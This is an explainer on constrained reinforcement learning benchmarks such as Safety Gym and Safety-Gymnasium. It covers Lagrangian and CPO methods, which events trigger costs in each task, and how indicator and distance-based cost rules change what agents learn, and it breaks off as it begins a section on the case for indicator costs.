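# Hand-written cost signals in constrained reinforcement learning benchmarks

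## Constrained reinforcement learning and the role of the cost signal

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, called the reward. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. In modern work, the policy is usually a neural network. An episode is a run of steps from a starting position to a stopping point. Training adjusts the network to increase the total reward per episode, which is the only objective in ordinary reinforcement learning.

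In constrained reinforcement learning, the environment returns both a reward and a cost at each step. The cost measures how unsafe the step was, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping the average total cost per episode under a limit. For example, a robot might earn reward for reaching goals and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a marked danger area. Researchers compare algorithms for this problem on benchmarks with hand-written cost rules, which are often a few lines of code. The cost rule is the agent's main source of information about what counts as dangerous.

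### The constrained problem

The formal name for this setup is a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define it as an ordinary decision problem plus a set of cost functions, each with its own limit. A policy is feasible if every expected cost total stays at or below its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy that earns the most reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the Safety Gym benchmark, use a version with a single cost:

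maximise J_R(π) = E[r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T]

subject to J_C(π) = E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here r and c are the reward and cost at each step, E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and d is the cost limit. The sum in the second line is the episode cost.

The limit applies to the average cost per episode. A policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 250 in the tenth averages 25, so the CMDP treats it as exactly as safe as a policy that incurs 25 every time. Stricter versions listed in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) include probabilistic constraints, which require the episode's total cost to stay within bounds with at least a set probability, and instantaneous constraints, which apply at every step. The average over whole episodes is still the common choice.

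The meaning of a cost limit also depends on whether future costs are discounted. Achiam and colleagues multiply a cost that arrives t steps into the future by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1, whereas Ray and colleagues count the cost of every step in full. With a cost of at most 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the discounted total can never exceed 100, however long the episode lasts.

### Why cost and reward are separate

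A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for each unit of cost. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post announcing the benchmark, illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision.

The post gives no figures, so the ones here are invented. Each trip earns 10, and each collision incurs a fine. A careful driver completes 5 trips an hour without a collision and earns 50. A reckless driver completes 8 trips an hour with 2 collisions. If the fine is 5, the reckless driver nets 70, and training will produce a reckless car. The fine has to exceed 15 before careful driving gives a higher return. But early in training, the car can't drive well in either style. If it completes 1 trip an hour and has 1 collision, a fine of 20 makes it lose 10 an hour, while a parked car loses nothing.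 The agent may well learn to stay parked and never become good enough to drive carefully. No fixed fine works throughout training, because it would have to be below 10 to keep the beginner on the road and above 15 to make the expert careful.

Ray and colleagues make much the same complaint. They say that too small a penalty gives unsafe behaviour, too severe a penalty may stop the agent learning anything, and no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training starts. They add that even a well-chosen fixed penalty does not account for safety during training. Achiam and colleagues had already encountered the problem in simulation. In their Ant-Circle task, a four-legged robot earns reward for running in a wide circle and incurs costs when it leaves a safe region narrower than that circle. The robot pursued reward and accumulated massive costs with a penalty coefficient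 of 1, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept costs down but never learned to collect any reward.

In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the penalty until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues give two further reasons for keeping reward and cost separate. First, a cost function for "do not physically strike a human" applies whatever the robot is building, so it should carry over between tasks better than a reward would. Second, safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which lowering the cost doesn't make the system meaningfully safer. The limit d represents that point, which a plain weighted sum of reward and cost does not include.

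Critics reply that someone must still write the cost function, and that an agent can satisfy a badly written constraint perfectly and still be unsafe. Ray and colleagues answer that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That seems a fair defence of constrained reinforcement learning in general, but a weak one of benchmarks with hand-written costs. Separating cost from reward replaces a fine with a limit, which is easier to interpret, but staying within the limit indicates safety only to the extent that the cost signal measures it.

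### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to adjust the fine automatically is the Lagrangian method. It folds the constraint into one objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes λ to lower it. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes λ as a learned price of constraint violation. One round of training goes like this:

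1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average their episode costs. This gives an estimate of J_C.
2. Move the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_C − d)), where η is a small learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls while it is under.
3. Update the policy to increase reward minus λ times cost, then start again.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of these algorithms, gives an example with a cost limit of 25, a starting multiplier (λ) of 0.001, a learning rate of 0.035 and a measured episode cost of 50. The cost exceeds the limit by 25, so the formula in step 2 raises λ to 0.001 + 0.035 × 25 = 0.876. If the next batch averages 40, λ rises by 0.525 to 1.401. If the cost then drops to 15, λ falls by 0.35 to 1.051.

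The multiplier λ is, in effect, a running sum of past excesses, which causes the method's best-known fault, oscillation of the cost around the limit d. λ grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks when the cost returns to the limit. The heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below d, λ falls, and the cost climbs again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports oscillation or overshoot in a majority of Safety Gym environments. To reduce it, the paper adds two terms to the multiplier, one proportional to the current excess and one that responds when the cost is rising.

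The method is also sensitive to its settings. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a large starting multiplier or learning rate can leave the agent with little reward, while small ones can leave it violating the constraint. Stooke and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct multiplier 10 times larger, so training proceeds differently under the old settings. The size of the cost relative to the reward therefore affects what an agent learns in practice, even where in theory it should not.

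Lagrangian methods are still used despite these problems. *SGPC* (2026) adds its own constraint to the policy update of Lagrangian algorithms, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller for the multiplier, again to reduce oscillation. But λ typically starts at or near zero and grows only after the policy exceeds the cost limit, so some violations early in training are almost unavoidable.

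### The cost critic

Step 3 above is difficult because a cost can come after the mistake that caused it. A robot that drives into a danger area incurs the cost when it enters, but the mistake was the turn it made some steps earlier, when the cost signal was still zero. The policy update needs some way to connect the cost to that turn.

The cost critic is a second network that predicts the expected future cost from a given state. Its prediction is V_C(s), and Q_C(s, a) is the expected future cost if the agent first takes action a. The difference, A_C = Q_C − V_C, is the cost advantage, which is positive when the action is more costly than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A reward critic provides the corresponding reward advantage, A_R, and the Lagrangian update makes actions with a high A_R − λ A_C more likely.

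Bista gives an example with a drone that serves a mobile network. Flying to a busy spot at high power has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, compared with 2.8 and 0.2 for hovering. On reward alone, flying to the busy spot scores higher. With λ = 4, subtracting λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage gives −0.4 for flying there and 2.0 for hovering, so hovering becomes the preferred action.

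After each step, training moves the critic's prediction V_C(s) towards the cost just incurred plus γ times the prediction for the next state. Costs incurred inside a danger area thus spread back to the predictions for the states that lead there. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 that is certain to arrive in 10 steps adds about 0.90 to the prediction, and one that is 100 steps away adds about 0.37. The agent can therefore learn to steer away before it enters the area, even though the cost signal stays at zero until then.

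A cost critic has no basis for predicting a nonzero cost until the agent has incurred one. If the critic predicts zero everywhere, A_C is also zero, and the policy update ignores safety whatever the value of λ. Ray and colleagues similarly point out that standard algorithms that learn no model of the environment and store no old experience must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

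Stooke and colleagues train separate critics for reward and cost because λ may change rapidly. If a single critic were trained on reward minus λ times cost, its predictions would go out of date each time λ changed.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, recalculates the weight on cost (the Lagrange multiplier) at every update instead of carrying it over from the last. It uses linear approximations to predict how a small change in the policy's parameters would affect reward and cost. It then finds the change with the largest predicted gain in reward that keeps the predicted cost within the limit d and the new policy close to the old one. A line search shrinks the step if, based on the sampled data, it would break the constraint. When no permitted step would bring the cost within the limit, CPO ignores reward for that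 update and takes a step only to reduce cost.

The method is appealing because its guarantee covers every update, while the Lagrangian method guarantees a safe policy only at the end of training. But the guarantee is approximate. In the worst case, the new policy can exceed the limit by √(2δ) · γε / (1 − γ)², where δ is the permitted distance between policies and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. At γ = 0.99, the factor γ / (1 − γ)² is 9,900, so the theoretical overshoot can be very large.

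In most of their experiments, Achiam and colleagues therefore added a safety factor to the cost, a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon. This estimate also smooths out costs that are zero on nearly all steps. Ray and colleagues left it out when they ran CPO on Safety Gym, where CPO kept costs within the limit less reliably than Lagrangian methods did.

### Four benchmarks

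OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019 to measure progress on safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without doing harm. It runs on the MuJoCo physics simulator and has 18 constrained environments, in which one of three robots reaches goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding various hazards.

safe-control-gym followed in September 2021 from the University of Toronto. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, wanted control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers to be able to compare their methods on the same tasks, so they combined the PyBullet simulator with CasADi, a tool that gives algorithms the equations of motion in symbolic form. The systems are small (a cart balancing a pole, and two simplified drones), and the constraints apply at every step and not to an episode total.

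*Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, January 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, collects tasks from earlier papers into 16 environments, one for each pairing of four agents with four tasks. Gronauer built them on PyBullet because most existing frameworks depended on MuJoCo, which was then proprietary.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is the successor to Safety Gym. Researchers at Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence released it in October 2023. They replaced a software link to MuJoCo that had lost support after 2021, and added camera-based tasks, multi-agent tasks and robot-hand tasks on the Isaac Gym simulator. They published it together with SafePO, which contains 16 algorithms. OpenAI has since archived Safety Gym, according to the project notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*. Gronauer has also archived Bullet-Safety-Gym,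 and the notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Bullet-Safety-Gym* refer users to Safety-Gymnasium and safe-control-gym.

Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym use the same constraint, J_C ≤ d, but measure safety over different periods. For Safety Gym, Ray and colleagues report the final policy's reward and average episode cost, along with the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps taken. If the cost rate times the episode length is at most d, then training episodes met the limit on average. They count all costs, not just the excess over d, reasoning that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. They acknowledge that a run with widely varying costs can have the same cost rate as a steady one, and that averaging over a long run can hide high costs early in training.

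Gronauer measures cost only after training, with exploration noise switched off, so violations during training don't count. He reasons that the simulator is for preparing a policy for a real robot, and a crash in simulation breaks nothing. That is sensible for his purpose, but it can change which algorithms look good. A Lagrangian agent might hit obstacles for its first million steps while λ rises, then end up within the limit. It would pass Gronauer's test without penalty, but Ray and colleagues' protocol would include all those collisions in its cost rate.

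## Which events trigger a cost in the four benchmarks

The benchmarks also differ in which events trigger a cost. A trigger is the condition that makes the cost signal nonzero on a given step, such as "the robot is inside a hazard circle". If nobody wrote a trigger for an event, the event adds no cost, and the agent has no reason to avoid it unless it also reduces the agent's reward.

The table lists the triggers in the main tasks. In the Goal, Push and Button tasks, the digit in the task's name is the difficulty level. Level 1 has some unsafe elements and level 2 has many. Level 0 has none, so the table leaves it out.

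| Benchmark | Task | What triggers a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium | Goal1 | Entering a hazard circle |
| | Goal2 | Entering a hazard circle; touching or moving a vase |
| | Push1 | Entering a hazard circle |
| | Push2 | Entering a hazard circle; touching a pillar |
| | Button1, Button2 | Entering a hazard circle; touching a gremlin (a moving block); pressing the wrong button |
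| Safety-Gymnasium only | Circle | Crossing a boundary wall out of the safe area |
| | Velocity | Moving faster than a set speed |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | Circle | Leaving the safety zone |
| | Gather | Touching a bomb |
| | Reach | Touching a solid obstacle or a zone with no solid body |
| | Run | Crossing a side boundary; moving faster than a set speed |
| safe-control-gym | All tasks | Any constraint function rising above zero |

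### Unsafe elements in Safety Gym

Safety Gym includes ready-made tasks and also lets users build their own. Ray and colleagues provide five kinds of unsafe element. A user can put any number of each kind into a scene and choose which kinds carry a cost.

Hazards are circles on the floor that a robot can drive across without slowing down. Pillars are rigid and fixed. Vases are small, light blocks that represent fragile objects and slide when the robot bumps into them. Gremlins are blocks that keep moving in a small circle. Buttons are fixed spheres that the robot presses by touching.

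An agent trained on reward alone has some reason to steer around pillars, because hitting one physically delays the robot and leaves it less time to earn reward. Crossing a hazard causes no delay and may be the shortest way to the goal, so only the cost signal gives the agent a reason to avoid hazards.

In tasks with buttons, the environment highlights one button at a time as the goal. Touching that button earns reward, and touching any other incurs a cost. After a correct press, the environment picks a new goal button, so pressing the same button again may incur a cost.

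Contact with a gremlin triggers a cost even when the robot is standing still, so the agent has to learn to keep out of a gremlin's path. *engine.py*, the file that builds Safety Gym's environments, also lists a cost for coming within 0.2 of a gremlin, although Ray and colleagues describe contact as the only trigger.

The same file has separate settings for how many elements of each kind a scene contains and whether they carry a cost. All five cost settings are off by default, so an element can be solid and visible to the robot's sensors without adding any cost. Plain walls have no cost setting, and a comment in the file describes them as "not associated with any constraint".

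### When a vase costs something

Three things about a vase can trigger a cost: contact with the robot, the vase's speed, and its distance from where it started. By default, contact and speed have a cost and the displacement cost is zero. The code ignores vase speeds below 0.0001 metres per second because simulated vases sink slightly into the floor, which creates noise.

Leaving out displacement can greatly reduce the total cost of a collision. Suppose a robot hits a vase at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode, and the vase slides for 5 steps before coming to rest somewhere else. With a cost of 1 for each unsafe step, the collision adds about 5 under the default rules. If displacement also had a cost, the collision would add about 900, because the vase would remain out of place until the episode ended.

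*CAL* (zifanwu, 2024), the code for a newer algorithm, includes a modified copy of Safety Gym and a test that illustrates the second rule. The test turns on all three triggers and drives a robot into a vase. It checks for contact and speed costs at the first hit, then for a displacement cost on every later step.

The default rules thus penalise hitting a vase but not leaving it in the wrong place. Either choice is defensible. A cost for displacement would run for the rest of the episode unless the robot put the vase back, and it would outweigh everything else the robot did. But an agent trained on the default rules learns nothing about restoring what it has disturbed.

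### How Safety Gym reports a cost

After each step, the environment returns the new observation, the reward and a dictionary called `info`. In the example that Ecosyste.ms reproduces from the project notes, the dictionary has two entries, `cost_hazards` for the cost from hazards and `cost` for the overall cost, which most algorithms use. ALF, a reinforcement learning library that supports Safety Gym, lists seven entries for particular triggers, with one each for hazards, pillars, buttons and gremlins, and three for vases.

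The code stops with an error if an episode's starting layout already produces a cost, so the robot never begins inside a hazard that carries one.

An ordinary violation doesn't end the episode. In zifanwu's copy of the code, a robot that hits something can keep earning reward until the step limit, which is 1,000 by default. This helps training because an early mistake doesn't waste the rest of the episode, but it also makes a collision a cost that the agent can recover from. A designer who wanted collisions to end the episode would have to add that rule.

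The exception is a failure of the physics simulator, which ends the episode at once. The code gives a reward of −10 and records an "exception" cost of 1, but does not calculate the overall cost on that step. Programs that add up only the overall cost, such as the sample program in the same copy, will not count the failure.

### Boundaries and speed limits

Ji and colleagues keep Safety Gym's elements in Safety-Gymnasium and add two more triggers. The first is a boundary wall, called a sigwall and used only in the Circle tasks. The robot earns reward for moving along a circle, part of which lies beyond the walls, and it incurs a cost when it crosses a wall from the inside to the outside. It therefore can't follow the full circle, which would earn the most reward, without incurring a cost.

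The second is speed. In the Velocity tasks, a robot earns more reward the faster it moves. The environment computes the robot's speed in the plane as √(v_x² + v_y²), where v_x and v_y are the components of its velocity, and compares it with a threshold.

Bullet-Safety-Gym also combines boundaries with a speed limit. In Gronauer's Run task, the robot earns reward for running down an avenue between two non-physical boundaries. It can pass through them, but doing so incurs a cost. Exceeding a speed threshold incurs a further cost.

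The basis for these speed thresholds is much less clear. In their list of constraints, Ji and colleagues give the formula for speed but no threshold, and they refer readers to the online documentation for details. Gronauer calls the threshold in Run "agent-specific" and gives no values. The choice matters because no particular speed is dangerous for a simulated robot on an empty track. A threshold above the robot's top speed would never trigger a cost, while one close to zero would make the task pointless.

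Gronauer's results give some idea of how strict the limits in Run are. Training on reward alone produced an average episode cost of about 232 for the Ball robot, whose episodes last at most 250 steps, and about 970 for the four-legged Ant, whose episodes last at most 1,000. If each unsafe step costs 1, these robots broke a limit on more than nine steps in ten. The boundaries probably account for little of this, since the reward is for running down the avenue. The speed thresholds therefore seem to lie well below the speeds the robots reach when trained on reward alone.

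This makes speeding a very different trigger from a collision. An agent that learns to run will exceed the speed limit almost at once and almost all the time, so it gets plenty of experience of the cost. Gronauer notes that policies in Run can overshoot the cost limit after only a few updates. Staying under the speed limit is difficult because the task rewards going faster, so the agent has to give up reward.

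Gronauer's other three tasks are closer to Safety Gym. In Circle, the reward rises with the robot's speed and its closeness to the edge of the circle, and the robot incurs a cost when it leaves a zone between two boundaries. In Gather, the robot collects green apples and incurs a cost for touching red bombs. Reach has a series of goals with obstacles in the way. Touching an obstacle incurs a cost, whether it is solid, like Safety Gym's pillars, or has no solid body, like its hazards.

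### Constraint functions in safe-control-gym

safe-control-gym uses the language of control engineering, in which "cost" usually has another meaning. Yuan and colleagues use the word for a quadratic measure of how far the system is from its target and how much its inputs differ from their reference values. They put a minus sign in front of this measure to obtain a reward. Their "cost" is therefore about performance. Safety comes in through separate constraint functions, which have to satisfy

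c^j(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every step i from 0 to L

Here x_i is the state of the system at step i, u_i is the controller's input to the motors, j indexes the constraints, and L is the number of control steps in an episode. A violation is any step on which at least one of the functions is above zero.

Suppose a cart must stay within 1 metre of the centre of its track. If x is the cart's position, this rule can be written as x − 1 ≤ 0 and −x − 1 ≤ 0. At x = 0.7 the left sides equal −0.3 and −1.7, so the cart satisfies both constraints. At x = 1.2 the first equals 0.2, so the cart violates that constraint. A quadratic function can describe a curved boundary. For example, x² + z² − 4 ≤ 0 requires a drone moving in a vertical plane to stay within 2 metres of the origin.

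Because the functions can include the input u, a designer can also limit commands, such as by capping a motor's thrust. Yuan and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks lists constraints on both state and input for safe-control-gym, but only on state for Safety Gym. None of Safety Gym's built-in triggers would add a cost for an extreme motor command that did no damage.

The environment evaluates the constraints at every step and returns the results in `info`. Yuan and colleagues describe no penalty for a violation and no early end to the episode. They leave the response to the algorithm because researchers in control and in reinforcement learning use constraints differently. A user could get a cost signal like Safety Gym's by assigning a cost of 1 to each step on which any constraint function is above zero. The paper measures safety in a similar way, as the fraction of time the system spends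 in violation.

In the cart-pole task with the traditional reward, an episode does end if the pole's angle passes a threshold. This rule is part of the task, separate from the constraints. The controller earns 1 for each step the pole stays upright and loses all later reward if it drops the pole, so it learns to keep the pole up from the reward alone.

safe-control-gym also provides the constraints as symbolic formulas. A controller with a model of the system can therefore check a planned movement against the formulas before it makes the movement. A standard agent in Safety Gym has no such formula and learns where the cost begins by incurring it.

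In the cart-pole experiments, this advance knowledge greatly reduced the training needed. GP-MPC, a controller that plans ahead with a learned model, minimised violations with far fewer training examples than a reinforcement learning agent with a safety layer, a network that corrects actions likely to break a constraint. The comparison somewhat favours GP-MPC, because it also started with an approximate model of the system's physics.

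An ordinary reinforcement learning agent with no safety mechanism also committed fewer violations as it trained, although it didn't match the safest methods. Keeping a pole balanced near its target probably keeps the system inside most sensible limits. In another experiment, Yuan and colleagues made the task conflict with the constraints by giving a drone a path that ran outside the permitted region. GP-MPC balanced following the path against meeting the constraints, while the agent with the safety layer had difficulty doing both.

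### Objects that cost nothing to hit

Every Goal1 scene in Safety Gym contains a vase, and the robot incurs no cost for hitting it. The same is true in the successor benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, where the cost table in *Goal* lists 8 hazards that carry a cost and 1 vase with "nothing" as its active constraint. Goal2 has 10 hazards and 10 vases, and the vases carry costs for contact and speed.

The agent in Goal1 receives 16 simulated distance readings for vases, the same number as for hazards. It could therefore learn to go around the vase just as it learns to go around a hazard, but nothing in its training signal encourages this. An agent that knocks the vase across the room in every episode can still finish with an episode cost of zero and count as perfectly safe.

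Goal1 and Goal2 thus differ in what counts as unsafe as well as in difficulty. Goal1 has 8 hazards in a 3 by 3 square and Goal2 has 10 in a 4 by 4 square, so the number of hazards per unit of floor falls from about 0.89 to 0.63. Vases, which have a cost only in Goal2, more than make up the difference. Training on Goal1 therefore gives a policy no incentive to treat vases with care when it moves to Goal2.

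Push1 has a similar gap. According to Safety-Gymnasium, the scene contains 2 hazards that carry a cost and 1 pillar that doesn't. This omission probably matters less in practice, since a pillar blocks the robot, while a vase gives way. The layout may lead the robot to avoid the pillar just to save time, but the robot might still brush against it on the way past.

Both gaps are deliberate. Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, the documentation page on scene elements, explains that an object that can carry a cost might not do so at every difficulty level, citing the vase in Goal1. Users can change the rule.

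Some modified copies of the benchmarks change the cost rule of a task but keep its name. In zifanwu's copy, Push1 has 4 hazards and 5 pillars in fixed positions, and touching a pillar incurs a cost, although a comment just above these settings still describes the pillars as unconstrained. The same copy removes the gremlins from Button2. According to the project notes, the changes speed up training, and all the algorithms in the accompanying paper ran on the same version, so comparisons within that paper are fair. Its Push1 results are not comparable with Ray and colleagues', because the agents had to avoid different things.

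The way the rules define an event leaves other gaps. As Ray and colleagues describe it, a hazard carries a cost when the agent enters it. In the Push tasks, the robot also moves a box, and under this rule it incurs no cost for pushing the box through a hazard while staying outside. That would be fine if the hazard represented a patch of ground that damages the robot, but a serious omission if it represented a place where people are standing.

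### Do constraints only move the specification problem?

These gaps strengthen the objection that someone must still write the cost function. Ray and colleagues connect this objection to the alignment problem, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Cost functions, like reward functions, can look correct and turn out to be wrong. On this view, constraints only move the alignment problem from the reward function to the cost function.

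According to the paper, hand-written specifications can fail by omitting a penalty for some unsafe behaviour or by accidentally encouraging harmful behaviour. The vase in Goal1, which carries no cost, is an example of the first failure, although the designers left the cost out on purpose. The hazard rule could produce the second. A robot that crosses a hazard slowly, in 20 steps, incurs a cost of 20, while one that races across in 5 steps incurs a cost of 5. If the hazard represents a crowded pavement, the rule favours racing across, which is the worse behaviour.

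Many safety researchers have therefore tried to avoid writing specifications by hand. Some train agents on human judgements, for example by asking people which of two behaviours they prefer. Others penalise side effects in general, or treat the initial state of the environment as evidence of what people want. The last two approaches might protect the vase in Goal1 without anyone mentioning vases. Moving the vase is a side effect of reaching the goal, and its starting position is evidence that someone may want it there.

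Ray and colleagues see constraints as compatible with this research, since algorithms could learn costs from human data too. They also conjecture that constraints would make safety requirements easier to learn and agents more reliable at meeting them. They argue that learning algorithms generally need less data when they can exploit a problem's structure, and that dividing instructions into things to do and things not to do is a useful structure of this kind.

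This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. All of its benchmark tasks use hand-written costs, so the experiments measure how well algorithms satisfy a given constraint, not whether anyone could have learned a better one. The hard part is knowing which costs a scene needs, not expressing them in the formalism. Ray and colleagues point out that suitable cost functions can express a vast range of constraints, and adding the vase to Goal1 takes a single switch.

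Newer software still leaves the user to decide what a cost means. *Cost Function*, a documentation page for another safe reinforcement learning toolkit, calls that meaning "entirely user-defined". It describes a two-stage design in which each state has a set of labels, such as "collision" or "near_obstacle", and a function turns the labels into a cost. Separating the detection of an event from the decision about how bad it is makes the rules easier to change, but an event without a label still adds no cost.

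The objection that constraints don't remove the specification problem seems right, but moving the problem into constraints has one practical benefit. When safety rules are separate from the reward, people can read them as a list. Anyone who checks the Goal1 settings, for example, can see that the vase carries no cost. That would be harder to spot in a reward function that mixed progress, speed and safety into one number. But the list helps only with objects that somebody thought to include. Safety Gym has a switch for vases because its designers anticipated them, and a real room will contain things they didn't anticipate.

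## How large the cost is at each step

A designer who has chosen a trigger still has to decide how large the cost is when it fires. Take a hazard circle of radius R, and let D be the distance from the robot to the circle's centre. Two simple rules are:

indicator cost: c = 1 if D ≤ R, otherwise 0

distance-based cost: c = max(0, R − D)

The quantity R − D is how far inside the edge the robot is. In a circle with a radius of 0.2 metres, a robot 0.05 metres inside the edge incurs a distance-based cost of 0.05, and a robot at the centre incurs 0.2. The indicator cost is 1 in both places. Both rules give zero outside the circle, so they mark the same steps as unsafe and differ only in how large a cost they assign to each one.

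### Which rule the benchmarks use

Published descriptions of Safety Gym disagree on whether the cost at each step is an indicator or depends on distance. Ray and colleagues state that all of their benchmark environments use indicator costs. But He, Zhao and Liu (2023), who tested *AutoCost*, their automatic search for better cost functions, on Safety Gym, give the distance-based formula for hazards in an appendix. The same formula appears in almost the same words in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models* (2022) and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

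The disagreement arises because Safety-Gymnasium's code computes the cost in two stages. The hazard object first applies the distance-based formula, which multiplies the radius minus the distance by a multiplier. An option called `constrain_indicator` then makes every cost either 1 or 0. It is on by default, according to *BaseTask*, the documentation page for the class that defines what tasks have in common. With a multiplier of 1, a robot 0.05 metres inside the edge first gets a cost of 0.05, which the environment then replaces with 1. If the option is off, the cost stays at 0.05.

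The original Safety Gym appears to work the same way. According to the notes in ALF, the benchmark turns every positive cost into 1, which would be pointless if the costs were already 0 or 1. Ray and colleagues also describe the indicator as the default form of a configurable cost function. Both benchmarks therefore use indicator costs by default, and the distance-based formula describes an intermediate value that an agent receives only if someone changes the setting.

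The code doesn't show which cost He and colleagues trained on. Their main text treats Safety Gym's own costs as indicators, which conflicts with their appendix. The appendix also gives a cost of 1 for touching a pillar, which again matches the code's rule for the individual object. They probably copied the object rules and left the option at its default, but this is a guess.

The choice of rule makes little difference to their main result, which is about reaching zero violations, because an episode cost of zero means under either rule that the robot never went inside a hazard. The choice would matter to anyone comparing nonzero costs from different papers.

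### A worked crossing

The table below gives the total cost when a robot crosses a hazard with a radius of 0.2 metres once in a straight line, moving either 0.02 or 0.04 metres per step. The figures come from the two formulas, not from a simulator.

| Closest approach to the centre | Indicator, 0.02 m per step | Distance-based, 0.02 m per step | Indicator, 0.04 m per step | Distance-based, 0.04 m per step |
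|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m (through the centre) | 20 | 2.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 0.15 m | 13 | 0.43 | 7 | 0.21 |
| 0.19 m | 6 | 0.04 | 3 | 0.02 |

The first row is easy to check by hand. The path through the centre is 0.4 metres long, so at the slower speed the robot spends 20 steps inside. Its depth rises steadily from 0 to 0.2 metres and then falls back to 0, so it averages 0.1. The total is 20 × 0.1 = 2.0.

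For a path that misses the centre by b, the length inside the circle is 2√(R² − b²). With b = 0.15, this is about 0.26 metres, or 13 steps. The robot's depth is at most 0.05 metres and averages about 0.032 metres, which gives a total of 0.43.

A path through the hazard's centre incurs about 1.5 times the cost of a path 0.15 metres from the centre under the indicator cost, and 4.7 times under the distance-based cost. Compared with a path that only clips the edge, it incurs about 3 times the cost under the indicator and about 48 times under the distance-based cost. The distance-based cost therefore distinguishes much more sharply between grazing a hazard and driving deep into it.

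When the limit allows some cost, an agent trained on the distance-based cost has a strong reason to stay away from the middle of a hazard but very little reason to avoid clipping the edge, since it can do that 48 times for the cost of one central crossing. This is sensible if the hazard represents something that gets gradually worse towards the middle, such as the heat around a fire, but very unsafe if the circle marks the top of a stairwell, where crossing the edge at all can cause a fall.

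The total cost also depends on the hazard's size. *Probabilistic Safeguard* tested hazards with radii of 0.15 and 0.30 metres. A robot crossing these through the centre at 0.02 metres per step would incur totals of 15 and 30 by the indicator, but about 1.1 and 4.5 by distance. Doubling the radius doubles the indicator total because the robot is inside for twice as long, and quadruples the distance total because the robot also gets twice as deep.

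### What else changes when the option is off

Turning `constrain_indicator` off adds information about depth, but it also makes hazard costs much smaller. In the example, the cost of a central crossing falls from 20 to 2.0, so the same numerical limit would allow ten times as many such crossings. Lagrangian methods are also sensitive to the size of the cost relative to the reward. To test whether graded costs produce better behaviour, an experiment has to adjust the limit and the multiplier's learning rate as well, or it will mostly measure the change of scale.

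The option also changes how hazards compare with other objects. According to Safety-Gymnasium, a robot incurs a fixed cost for touching a pillar or pressing a wrong button, no matter how hard it does so. With the option on, a step in contact with a pillar and a step inside a hazard both cost 1. With it off and all the multipliers at 1, the pillar still costs 1, but a step inside a 0.2-metre hazard costs at most 0.2, so the pillar costs at least five times as much. This ratio comes from measuring the hazard in metres and is not evidence that pillars are more dangerous.

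### Why fast crossings are cheaper

In the table, doubling the speed halves every total (apart from rounding). This isn't a quirk of either formula. If the cost at each step depends only on where the robot is, the total for a crossing is

total cost ≈ average cost along the path × length of path inside ÷ distance moved per step

The total cost of crossing a hazard is divided by the agent's speed, so a faster crossing gives a lower total. Grading the cost by depth changes the cost at each step but not the division by speed, so the agent still has an incentive to cross hazards quickly.

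In the Goal tasks, the reward also favors speed. The robot gets a new goal each time it reaches one, so a faster robot can collect more reward in an episode. If a robot is going to cross a hazard anyway, crossing it faster can both lower its cost and increase its reward.

The same effect weakens Ray and colleagues' argument that a lower cost rate means fewer unsafe events. With indicator costs, the cost rate is the share of training steps that were unsafe, and that share can fall even if the number of incidents doesn't. If a robot makes the same number of crossings in the same number of steps, but makes each one twice as fast, its cost rate halves.

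An agent that crosses a hazard quickly incurs less total cost. This is a flaw if the hazard represents a crowded pavement, as in the earlier example, but not if it represents toxic gas, where the harm grows with the time spent inside.

A designer can remove the effect by multiplying the cost at each step by the distance the robot moved in that step. The central crossing then has a total cost of 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 at the slower speed and 10 × 0.04 = 0.4 at the faster one. Multiplying by the square of the distance would give the faster crossing twice the total cost of the slower one. Either change takes one line of code, once the designer notices that the original rule gives faster crossings a lower total cost.

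### The case for indicators

Indicator costs are crude. The best argument for choosing them anyway comes from Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted video game designers to be able to state how a character should behave and get that behaviour without rounds of tuning.

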